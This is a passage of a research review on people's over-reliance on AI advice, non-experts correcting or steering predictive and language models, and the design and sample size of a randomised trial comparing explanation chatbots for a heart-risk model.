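Making people more sceptical of all the model's advice would do little good, because they would also reject correct advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that most of the performance loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad. Following the model too often or too rarely overall accounted for a modest part, and explanations brought no significant improvement. A remedy therefore has to help people judge the advice in individual cases.

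A general warning can change how people read an explanation. In Tešić and Hahn's study, a note about correlation and causation made people less willing to recommend acting on a model's factors, but the note didn't address whether a given prediction was right. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He et al., a tutorial about a system's limitations reduced over-reliance.

In the bike-rental study, Kruschel and colleagues also warned everyone beforehand that the model was imperfect. Participants later beat the model, but they had all practised with feedback too, so it's unclear whether the warning helped. The high share of bad predictions during practice may have made people more suspicious of the model than they would be in normal use.

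A warning about the individual case seems more promising. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that software should check whether the inputs are unusual compared with the training data and show the result separately, before the narrative. For the heart patient, a simple range check would flag a BMI of 3.3, and the language model couldn't explain it away. They haven't tested this with people.

Links to sources gave the best results in the Theta study, though most people ignored them. A heart-risk chatbot could offer the patient's record and figures on how often the model had been wrong for similar patients. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* provides some indirect support for offering sources. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI system, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. But these were correlations,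 and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence in the first place.

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance. The loan study used a mild form by making everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but many still gave up correct answers.

The evaluative chatbot was meant to make people reconsider their own reasons. Its users had an RSR of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for users of the ordinary button chatbot, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in trust or reliance. This may be because the chatbot compared people's reasons with the model's explanations. When the model was wrong, someone with good reasons for disagreeing would have learned only that the model had ranked the features differently.

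A chatbot could instead present the case against the prediction. Lukassen and colleagues note that other researchers have developed dissenting explanations and devil's-advocate prompts, but that nobody has yet applied them to narratives of this kind. A chatbot could also ask users for facts that the model lacks, such as whether a high BMI comes from muscle. None of the chatbots in these experiments asked for such facts.

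## Can non-experts correct or steer a model by talking to it?

If the weightlifter tells a chatbot that their high BMI comes from muscle, the chatbot could leave the model unchanged and pass this on to whoever reads the score. The remark could also lead to a change in the model, which would change other people's scores too. Researchers use "steering" to mean changing how a model behaves through feedback, edits to its data or features, or direct controls.

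A chatbot could offer several kinds of change, and they affect different people:

| What the user changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One person's record | Correct 1 hour of exercise to 4 | Only that person's score changes |
| The training data | Leave out patients whose exercise nobody recorded | Anyone's score can change after retraining |
| The features | Add body fat as an input | Anyone's score can change after retraining |
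| A learned curve | Add points for people who never exercise | Scores change at once for everyone in that range |
| The language model | Make the chatbot's answers shorter | The wording changes, but the scores don't |

Editing a curve requires a model like the one in the bike-rental study, which learned one curve per feature and added them up. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing such curves. Because the model only adds the curves, a user can edit one without changing the rest. But the training algorithm fitted all the curves together, so the others may still compensate for an error the user has removed.

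### Steering without a chatbot

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested explanatory debugging, an idea some of them had proposed in 2010. In this approach, the system explains a prediction and the user explains a correction back. Their program sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It showed the words it relied on as bars, and users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar up to make a word count for more.

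The program estimated how likely each word was in messages about a topic:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{topic}) = \frac{p + F}{\sum p + \sum F}$$

Here *F* is how often the word appears in the training messages on that topic, *p* is an extra count that normally equals 1, and the sums run over all words. Dragging a bar up raises *p*, as if the word had appeared more often in those messages. Suppose the hockey messages contain 100 words in total, the program's vocabulary has 40 different words, and "goalie" appears once. The probability of "goalie" is then 2/140, or 1.4%. If a user raises its *p* to 6, the probability becomes 7/145, or 4.8%.

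In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had half an hour to improve a classifier trained on only ten messages. Forty saw the explanations and could edit the words, while the other 37 could only label messages as hockey or baseball. The first group's classifiers scored higher on F1 (0.85 against 0.77), a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. That group also labelled fewer messages, 47 on average compared with 182.

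The editors scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked, but they may have read some answers off a chart they had during the test, which showed important words like the one in the program. Their advantage in accuracy depended on the program using a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt the classifiers with every word from the labelled messages, the classifiers from people who had only labelled did better (0.94 against 0.87). Editing a model directly therefore seems most useful when labelled examples are scarce.

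*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a model that predicts diabetes from the records of 768 women. The records had visible flaws, including many zeros that made no medical sense. The users were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees, who knew about diabetes care but were not experts in machine learning. They could change the training data by hand, choosing which features to keep and setting upper and lower limits for each, or they could select detected problems, such as extreme values, for the software to correct. The software then retrained the model and showed its new accuracy on the dashboard.

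In the first study, 70 people tried to raise the model's accuracy within 15 minutes. One group saw explanations of the training data, such as its quality and the spread of each feature. Another saw explanations of the model, such as SHAP importance and decision rules, and a third saw both. Of the 18 people who saw both, 16 (89%) improved the model, and their models' final accuracy was significantly higher than in either other group. The paper reports that 59% of the data group and 40% of the model group improved the model, but these percentages fit the group sizes only if they are swapped. Final accuracy didn't differ clearly between these two groups (p = .10).

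Seeing both kinds of explanation was also more work, and it didn't improve tested understanding, felt understanding or trust. The extra work may have affected the main result by changing who finished. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who didn't finish the task or the questions. If they assigned people evenly, about 31 to a group, the group with both explanations lost about 13 people, while the other two lost about 6 and 4. The people who stayed in that group may have been the more capable ones.

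Bhattacharya and colleagues also interviewed 30 other healthcare workers, and 16 of them found explanations of the model alone insufficient. They already had views about which features matter for diabetes, and a chart of feature importance didn't show them what to change.

A later experiment compared the two ways of changing the data. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 37 healthcare experts the manual controls and another 37 the automated ones.

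| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| People who raised the model's accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Share of attempts that raised it | 71% | 51% |
| Change in tested understanding | Improved (p = .019) | No clear change (p = .093) |

A randomly chosen user from the manual group would end up with a more accurate model than one from the automated group about 77% of the time. Improvement in understanding didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .68), and trust barely changed in either.

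*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) reports that the three studies involved 174 healthcare experts in total, and that people with more experience in their field used the manual controls more effectively. The studies are good evidence that people without machine-learning training can raise a model's measured accuracy. It is less certain whether the models became better for new patients, because participants saw the new accuracy after every attempt, and those in the first study kept their best attempt. With a small dataset, some versions will score higher by luck, and neither experiment reports a final check on new patients.

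### One spoken correction, step by step

With a chatbot, a user could type a sentence instead of using the dashboard's switches and sliders. Suppose the heart-risk model had a learned curve for exercise instead of the fixed 1.5 points per hour. A nurse notices that a 60-year-old smoker with a BMI of 28 who never exercises gets only 46 points, and tells the chatbot, "The model should not treat low exercise as harmless."

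The nurse is right that the curve is wrong, but doesn't know why. The curve adds nothing for 0 hours of exercise, when it should add 4.5 points and bring this patient to 50.5, which is high risk. Of the patients with a 0 on record, 60% come from a sports clinic that never fills in the field, and they actually exercise 5 hours a week on average. Compared with the average person, the clinic's patients should get 3 points less and the real non-exercisers 4.5 points more, but the model has learned the average across both groups, which is zero.

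The chatbot first has to interpret the sentence, which could refer to this patient or to everyone, and "low" could mean no exercise or less than 3 hours. If the chatbot guesses, it may make the wrong edit. With function calling, it could also choose the wrong program or inputs, as it can when answering a question.

Next, the chatbot should propose an exact edit, such as "Add 4.5 points for everyone with 0 hours on record." Otherwise, the nurse can't know what they are agreeing to. The language model may suggest the edit, but something else should test it. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), for example, a language model proposes new features and a separate predictive model measures whether they help.

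The test is a preview on held-out cases, meaning patients whose outcomes the clinic knows but whose records played no part in training. These invented results show how many of 1,000 such patients the model would put in the wrong class:

| Patients | Now | Add 4.5 points at 0 hours | Treat the sports clinic's zeros as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exercise (100) | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| Sports clinic (150) | 6 | 14 | 6 |
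| Everyone else (750) | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| All (1,000) | 141 | 137 | 129 |

The nurse's edit corrects the prediction for the current patient and lowers the total number of errors. But it more than doubles the errors for the sports clinic's patients, because it adds points for inactivity to people who exercise a lot. A preview with only the total would not show this increase. Seeing the results by group gives someone a reason to look at the clinic's records, find the blank fields and correct the data instead.

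A preview can also help reveal a user's mistaken belief. One nurse in the EXMOS interviews said that some doctors might consider insulin important for predicting diabetes but nurses didn't. If that nurse had removed insulin from the model, the change would have affected every patient's prediction. Testing the edit on held-out cases would show a loss of accuracy, but this test can't detect a mistake that is also in the records. For example, if doctors had often missed heart disease in women, a correct edit that raised women's scores would appear to make the model less accurate.

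Some corrections are meant to make a model fairer rather than more accurate. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023) asked laypeople whether a model's loan decisions were fair, and used their answers to retrain both a shared model and a personal one for each participant. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) extends explanatory debugging by having users look for biases that conflict with their own idea of fairness. People may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for a fairer model, so software shouldn't automatically reject every edit that lowers accuracy. They may also disagree about what is fair, in which case a shared model can't match everyone's views.

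Confirming a change to the model should take more than a user clicking "yes", because the chatbot could otherwise turn a passing complaint into a change for every patient. Several healthcare workers in the EXMOS interviews wanted colleagues to approve changes, and one suggested that a group of nurses and doctors review each proposal. A heart patient should be able to correct their own record and object to the model, but the clinic needs to decide who may change the model for others.

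After approval, the software retrains the model and keeps the old version so that the clinic can undo the change. Without retraining, the chatbot may accept the correction while the model stays the same. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect. Retraining can also shift other curves, so the software has to repeat the check on the new model, preferably with patients it didn't use for the preview.

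Finally, the chatbot reports that this patient's score rose from 46 to 50.5, and that errors fell from 25 to 13 among people who never exercise and stayed at 6 for the sports clinic. The software should supply these figures, since a language model could misstate them. Without a report, people can't tell whether their correction had any effect. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people edited the concepts that a model used to give advice. In one analysis, only 12 edits changed the model's prediction, which suggests the model wasn't sensitive to the concepts people edited.

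### How much of this has anyone tested?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers asked non-experts to change a predictive model through a language-model chatbot and then measured the result on new cases. Bhattacharya and colleagues expected conversation to be less work than their manual controls, but left this for future research.

The closest experiment used a different kind of model, one that learns programs from demonstrations. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system an activity by acting it out and describing it aloud, and corrected its mistakes in the same way. After correction, usually a single round, the learned programs were 16.7% more complete. They were also 6.9% more correct, but that gain could be due to chance (p = .10). Eighteen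 of the 20 said correcting the system was easy, even though it did not clearly make the system more accurate.

Other studies include some of the necessary parts:

- Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*, had a language model propose new features while people chose between pairs of proposals. The system asked for help only when the alternative could plausibly beat its current favourite, and kept a feature only if accuracy on validation data rose. This improved the models and reduced the users' mental effort, but the method relies on experts such as machine-learning practitioners.
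- *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) compared a language-model interface with ordinary programming. Its 15 participants had varied technical backgrounds, and they built new classifiers instead of correcting existing ones.
- *Chat-CBM* (2025) lets users instruct an image classifier in words, for example to focus on size when telling two birds apart. A language model makes the final classification, so the instruction works without retraining. The published accuracy figures show how well the classifier works, not whether laypeople would give it good instructions.

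Users also have to notice an error before they can correct it. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* found no earlier research that directly tested whether a language-model chatbot helps people spot a model's errors, and the chatbot users in its own study did no better than people given written answers. A clinic that let patients or nurses edit a model by chat today would be relying on a plausible but unproven design.

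### Controls for the language model itself

More research exists on how people steer language models. The usual way is to write an instruction, such as "keep it short". Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers instead. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect these lists for texts that have a certain quality, such as recommending expensive restaurants, and for texts with the opposite quality. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. If the lists had only two numbers and the averages were (4, 1) for expensive and (1, 3) for cheap, the direction would be (3, −2). The software then adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

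$$\text{new activations} = \text{old activations} + \text{strength} \times \text{direction}$$

A positive strength pushes the answer towards expensive restaurants and a negative one towards cheap ones. The user needs only a slider.

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2026) tested three such controls with 14 people, using Gemma 2, a small language model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers found the direction by training a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. Participants planned a holiday, shopped for a gift, and looked for restaurants and recipes, using a different chatbot for each task. They had rated their preferences beforehand, for example from budget to luxury, so the researchers could measure how closely the chatbots' answers matched those ratings.

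| Control | How it sets the strength | Correlation between preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | The user moves it at any time | 0.46 |
| Calibration | The user repeatedly picks the better of two answers before the chat | 0.59 |
| Learning | The software infers it from the user's messages | 0.26 |
| Ordinary chat | No steering | 0.11 |

The slider and calibration seem to have matched people's preferences better than ordinary chat. But the calibrated strength had almost no relation to what the chatbot recommended (a correlation of 0.04). Calibration had set one participant's chatbot to "budget", but they kept typing requests for something more luxurious. So some of the good match probably came from what people typed. Judging by the p-values, the researchers also counted each answer separately, which overstates the certainty because all the answers came from 14 people.

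Participants didn't rate any of the steered chatbots clearly higher than ordinary chat for satisfaction, control or likelihood of using it again, though they did expect the steered ones to remember their preferences better. Everyone's top-rated chatbot was a steered one, but three of the four chatbots were steered, which biases that comparison towards steering. Bo and colleagues also describe their ordinary chat as a weak baseline, because it gave people no help with writing instructions.

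Finding a steering strength that works can be difficult. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) produced 1.4 million steered answers with three language models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 qualities such as using emojis or sounding like a caring friend. Depending on the model and method, only 11 to 23% of the answers showed the quality and still made sense. The quality didn't appear when the strength was too low, and the answer stopped making sense when it was too high. These averages include many badly chosen strengths, so a tuned slider would do better. But the right strength varied between qualities and questions, so one setting may not work for every request.

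People can also fix an error this way without understanding it. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants used activation steering on two errors, one caused by misleading writing in an image and one by gender bias. All eight corrected both, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.3 for the second. One participant fixed the first error on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the part of the model responsible. Like the nurse's edit, such a fix could create new errors in other cases.

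In a heart-risk chatbot, a slider could make the answers simpler or more detailed without changing the patient's score of 59. A slider for a more reassuring tone would be riskier, because the language model might understate the result as well as soften the wording. Displaying the score through a fixed template would at least keep the number unchanged.

### Asking people what they want

A slider helps only if someone has already chosen the right quality to adjust. People often have a goal they can't describe precisely. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to draw out such goals with structured questions. Their system divides a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website, into a tree of smaller decisions. For each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses the answers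 to revise the remaining questions, then writes a detailed description of the website.

The researchers compared the result with a full list of what the user was supposed to want. The figures show the average share of those requirements that the descriptions met, over 37 websites:

| Language model | No questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
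| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The 54% improvement highlighted in the abstract is Gemini's gain from structured questions over free conversation, but Gemini did worse with free conversation than with no questions. Compared with no questions, structured questions improved Gemini's results by 19% and Claude's by about 4%. Structured questions gave the best results with all three language models, while free conversation was worse than no questions for two of them.

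Another language model played every non-expert user in the table. Its instructions included the full list of requirements, so it always knew what it wanted, which real users often don't. The test with a real user involved one non-expert and ten websites. The descriptions improved as that person answered more questions, but the test didn't compare this with free conversation. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal, and say they don't intend it for safety-critical uses.

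The same kind of question could help with the nurse's correction. The chatbot could ask whether the problem affects one patient, everyone who never exercises, or everyone below a certain number of hours of exercise, rather than guess what "low exercise" means. "I don't know" should be one of the choices, because a nurse who has seen a single odd score may not know how widespread the problem is.

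## How should a randomised experiment with non-experts be designed?

Unlike a SHAP chart, a free-form chatbot explains in words, lets people choose what to ask, and uses a language model to write the answers. An experiment that compares only these two can show that one works better, but not why.

*Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance* (Lomo and Singh, 2025) describes a planned comparison of this kind. People try to detect deception with help from an AI system that explains its advice through either static visualisations or a dialogue in ordinary language. Lomo and Singh expected the dialogue to make people better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026) are less hopeful in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, which describes a follow-up with 100 people and a set of hotel reviews. They suggest that a conversation may seem more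 human and so persuade people unintentionally. The published abstracts give no results for either experiment.

### Six arms that differ by one step

A trial with more groups, or arms, can separate the changes. Suppose the participants act as health coaches and use the heart-risk model to decide which of 20 past patients to send to a doctor. The researchers know which of these patients later developed heart disease. Everyone sees the patient's record and the model's prediction, and the arms differ in what comes with it:

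| Arm | What people get | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only the prediction | |
| Placebic prose | A text that sounds like an explanation but gives no reasons | Text is present |
| Static report | Results of the explanation methods, in fixed sentences | The text is informative |
| Button dialogue | The same sentences, in reply to questions picked from a list | Interactivity |
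| Template chatbot | The same sentences, in reply to typed questions | People use their own words, which a language model has to interpret |
| Free-prose chatbot | Answers that a language model writes from the same results | Free wording |

The static report should reveal one answer at a time, so that its pacing matches that of the button dialogue. The two differed in pacing in the income experiment by Mindlin and colleagues. Both chatbots should use the same language model to choose functions, so that only the last step differs. The loan study, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had no template chatbot that accepted typed questions. Its GPT-4 chatbot differed from the button version both in letting users type questions and in how it worded answers, so nobody knows which of these differences made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

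One way to write the placebo text is to use a real narrative about a different case, as in *Quality Without Usefulness*. This keeps the length and style realistic, but a careful reader may notice mismatches, such as a BMI of 24 in the text and 33 in the record. The experiment then measures the effect of these errors as well as the effect of the text.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared useful explanations with placebic ones, which give no real reason. Participants practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. The placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while the useful one described which pieces the move attacked. Satisfaction didn't differ clearly between the two groups, but the group given useful explanations did better in later puzzles without help (p = .024).

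Sentences that don't explain the prediction suit the heart-risk trial better, for example "The model compared this patient's details with patterns in many earlier records." This placebic text should be as long as the static report and as easy to read. Researchers should also tell participants in every arm that software produced the text. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study in which placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human.

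A seventh arm could present arguments for and against each prediction. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Its figures imply that people accepted 53% of wrong answers shown alone, 58% of those shown with an argument in favour, and 47% of those shown with arguments on both sides. Chance could easily explain these gaps, because each group had 25 people and each person saw four wrong answers. The idea would be better tested in a separate trial, since adding it here would leave fewer participants for the main comparisons.

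### Choosing the patients

The experiment should include enough patients the model gets wrong to measure whether people resist bad advice. Of these patients, RSR (resistance to wrong advice) counts only those the person judged correctly at first. In a pilot for the loan study, 20 people without AI advice judged about 60% of the applicants correctly. If people had the same 60% chance of being right at first about each patient the model gets wrong, someone who saw three such patients would have a 6% chance (0.4³) of misjudging all three, and their RSR couldn't be calculated. With six such patients, that chance falls to 0.4%, and the average person would judge 3.6 of them correctly at first.

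Making half of the predictions wrong would give even more usable cases. Palod and colleagues did this because people who trust a nearly perfect system are almost always right, which makes all explanations look good. But so many errors may make people unusually suspicious of the model. Kruschel and colleagues plan to use a more realistic error rate in the next version of their bike-rental study, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. For the heart-risk trial, 14 correct predictions and 6 wrong ones would be a reasonable compromise, and would match the 70% accuracy in the loan study. All participants should know the model's accuracy beforehand.

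Two of the six wrong predictions should come from unusual inputs, such as a mistyped BMI of 3.3. At least two correct predictions should also involve unusual but genuine inputs, or participants could learn that any unusual input means a wrong prediction. The other cases should include both high-confidence and low-confidence predictions, as in the loan study.

If every participant saw the same six mistakes, the results might hold only for those six. Palod and colleagues gave everyone four fixed problems and drew four more at random from a large set. The fixed problems allow a direct comparison between arms, and the random ones show whether the result extends to other cases. The heart-risk trial can likewise show every participant the same patients for half of the cases and draw the rest at random.

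### What participants do

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends a pilot and public registration of the plan in advance, so that researchers can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The trial could then run as follows:

1. Adults over 40 without machine-learning training answer attention checks. They also predict, by intuition alone, how the model would classify 12 patients.
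2. Software assigns each person to an arm at random.
3. For each of the 20 patients, the person makes a decision and states how confident they are. They then see the prediction and any explanation for up to three minutes, and decide again. They do ten patients on one day and ten on the next.
4. The explanations disappear. The person predicts the model's output for 12 new patients and judges which of 12 further predictions are wrong.
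5. The person enters their own details, receives their own score, and uses their arm's explanation to plan how to lower it.
6. Those with a high score answer questions again eight weeks later.
7. Participants who work in healthcare return for a separate session in which they try to correct the model.

Participants should earn a meaningful bonus for correct decisions. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, up to $2, on top of a base payment of $3.

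Everyone should also receive standard advice on heart health in step 5, because a person at risk who gets the placebic text could otherwise have no useful information. After the follow-up, the researchers should give participants in every arm a full explanation.

### What to measure

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Correct predictions of the model's output, before and after |
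| Error detection | How well people tell wrong predictions from right ones once the explanations are gone |
| Appropriate reliance | RAIR (switching to correct advice) and RSR (resisting wrong advice) |
| Confidence against correctness | Squared gap between stated confidence and the result |
| Recourse | Whether the plan brings the score below 50, and whether the person has acted on it after eight weeks |
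| Steering | Errors on patients whom nobody saw during the task, in total and by group |

RSR should be the main outcome, because over-reliance was the harm found in the loan study and final accuracy can hide it. A preregistered experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. In it, 320 people predicted incomes or students' results with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the advice more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = .03), but their accuracy hardly changed. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

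To compare confidence with correctness, researchers can ask people to state how sure they are as a percentage. Someone who is 80% sure scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if wrong. A lower average is better. An explanation that makes people more confident but no more accurate will usually raise the average.

For recourse, software can check each plan by running the model again with the planned changes. It should also flag plans that would lower the score without improving health, such as stopping a blood-pressure medicine. Follow-up is harder because many people won't come back. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for company, 439 of 1,182 participants (37%) completed a second survey about a year later. A follow-up at eight weeks should lose fewer people and is still long enough to see whether someone has started to exercise. *AI for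 Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of similar length, in which students on three US campuses used a well-being chatbot for six weeks.

The steering task needs a model with a flaw the researchers know about, such as the sports clinic's model, which reads blank exercise fields as zeros. Participants in every arm use the same form to propose a correction and preview it on one set of patients. The researchers then score the correction on a different set. They should report both the total change in errors and the largest increase in any group, because the total can hide harm to one group, as it did with the nurse's edit.

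### Telling false answers from persuasive true ones

If people in the free-prose arm accept more wrong advice, the chatbot may have given them false explanations, or it may have described the model correctly but too convincingly. These problems need different fixes, so the software should log each question and answer, along with the function the language model called, its inputs and its output. Code can compare the ranks, signs and values in the answer with that output. People should also read a random sample of answers, because the code won't detect an invented cause such as alcohol use.

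The log alone can't show whether false answers made people do worse. Language models make more errors when a SHAP value is surprising, and people may find those patients harder to judge. People who received false answers might therefore have done worse even if the answers had been true.

Splitting the free-prose arm into two random groups solves this problem. In one group, the software checks each answer before it appears and has the language model rewrite any that fail. The other group sees the first draft, after the same delay. Suppose RSR is 0.30 with the template chatbot, 0.22 with checked prose and 0.18 with unchecked prose. Fluent but true wording would then account for a drop of 0.08, and false answers for a further 0.04. Errors that the check misses would count towards the effect of wording, so the human readers also have to estimate how many remain.

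Researchers could instead write false explanations on purpose. Danry et al. (2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. But a clinic needs to know how much damage its chatbot's ordinary mistakes do, which an experiment with deliberate lies doesn't measure.

### How many people?

The number of people depends on the smallest difference that the trial should be able to detect. Researchers usually express it as a standardised effect, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between people). For two arms of equal size, each needs

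$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

In the loan study, average RSR was 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the GPT-4 chatbot, with standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.29. The combined standard deviation is √((0.44² + 0.29²)/2) = 0.37, so *d* is 0.18/0.37, or about 0.48. Detecting a fall that large takes about 68 people per arm. Smaller effects need far more, because halving the effect quadruples the number:

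| Standardised effect | Difference in RSR, if the standard deviation is 0.37 | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.32 | 21 |
| 0.48 | 0.18 | 68 |
| 0.30 | 0.11 | 175 |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 392 |

The bike-rental study had 42 people, or about 21 per arm, so it could reliably detect only very large effects. If Lomo and colleagues divided their 100 participants equally, they could detect effects of about 0.56. For their four original arms, He and colleagues calculated that they needed 244 people, or 61 per arm. A comparison of two arms that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 in RSR. Their dashboard (0.29) and button chatbot (0.23) differed by only 0.06, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

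For the heart-risk trial, 68 people per arm would be too few. The GPT-4 chatbot differed from the dashboard in several ways, and free wording alone probably has a smaller effect, so it is safer to plan for an effect of 0.3. The trial also has three main comparisons (presence of text, interactivity and free wording), each of which could produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5% limit by three to allow for this raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 20.9, which gives 233 people per arm.

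The trial should also be able to show that a difference is too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance to treat effects smaller than about 5 percentage points as negligible. They would conclude that narratives made no practical difference only if, given their data, the probability that the effect was that small was at least 95%. In their first experiment, this probability was only 35% for the comparison between judges who had the narrative, SHAP values and accuracy figures and judges who had none of these. In the heart-risk trial, showing that two arms differ by less than 0.10 in RSR would take about 238 people per arm if the arms really are equal.

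A size of 240 per group meets both goals. Splitting the free-prose arm in two makes seven groups and 1,680 people. If each person takes part for 90 minutes at £8 an hour, the rate in the loan study, the basic payments come to about £20,000. A team that can't afford this should drop arms instead of shrinking them. Comparing only the template and free-prose chatbots would still be useful.

Showing each person more wrong predictions also makes the trial more sensitive. Suppose people's true rates of resisting wrong advice average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With two usable cases per person, chance raises the standard deviation of measured RSR to 0.34, and detecting a difference of 0.12 takes about 124 people per arm. With four usable cases, the standard deviation is 0.28, and about 84 people per arm are enough.

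Even this trial would be too small to compare in detail what people do afterwards. If a quarter of participants have a high score and 37% of those return for the follow-up, about 156 remain, or 22 per group. The researchers should therefore plan to combine groups at that stage, for example by comparing everyone who had a dialogue with everyone who didn't.

### What could go wrong

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if the researchers keep the people they assigned. The loan study recruited 352 people for its four original arms and excluded 107 of them. Shymanski and colleagues removed 163 of 371 attempts at the test puzzles because people hadn't finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. Their score also measured mistakes and speed, so the filter may have removed some of the evidence on whether explanations helped. The heart-risk trial runs attention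 checks before assignment, and its main analysis includes everyone in their assigned arm, however badly they did. If more people drop out of one arm than another, the researchers should report it and test how far the result depends on the missing people.

Unequal time is harder to avoid, and tiredness may have contributed to over-reliance in the loan study. The three-minute limit and the break between the two days reduce this problem. Researchers should randomise the order of patients so that they can check whether people resist wrong advice less often towards the end of a session. Small features of the display also matter. In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, and Shymanski and colleagues suspect that this annoyed people and hid the benefit of the explanation.

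Some participants will barely use the chatbot, as in the bike-rental study. If half ignore it and are unaffected by it, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs four times as many participants. The loan study required people to open at least two explanations per case, but a clinic can't force its patients to ask questions. A compromise is to require questions during practice and make them optional afterwards. The main result is then the effect of offering the chatbot. Dividing that effect by the share of people who used the chatbot estimates the effect on users, if the offer alone changes nothing.

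Paid online workers may behave differently from patients. They are used to attention checks, and a wrong decision about a stranger costs them only a few pence. Giving participants their own score gives them a personal stake in part of the trial, but someone who joined for the money may still care less than someone whose doctor is worried. Researchers should therefore repeat the most important comparison, between the template and free-prose chatbots, with clinic patients. Online workers may also use a language model to answer, as some of Barbu and colleagues' participants apparently did.

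The chatbot can change during the trial if an outside company updates the language model. Researchers can prevent this by running an open model on their own computers. All arms should also run at the same time, unlike in the loan study, which added its GPT-4 arm later. Newer language models had appeared by the time Marusich and colleagues finished collecting data. The researchers also generated explanations with those models, found them similar to the original ones, and don't expect that newer models would have changed the results much.

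Reports should give enough detail for others to make such comparisons. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) follows GUIDE-LLM, a checklist that covers what a language model did in a study, how the researchers accessed it and whether people checked its output. Participants in that study all read texts written in advance. Researchers who use a live chatbot should also publish the conversations, with personal details removed, because each person gets different answers.

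Using language models as participants would make the trial much cheaper, but the models may not need the advice. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier experiment on reliance, with language models in place of the human participants. In one of the two tasks, the models were so accurate on their own that advice could improve their answers very little. Language models can still help prepare the trial, for instance by testing whether the chatbot handles unclear questions, but they can't show whether a person given a worrying score would accept it if it were wrong.
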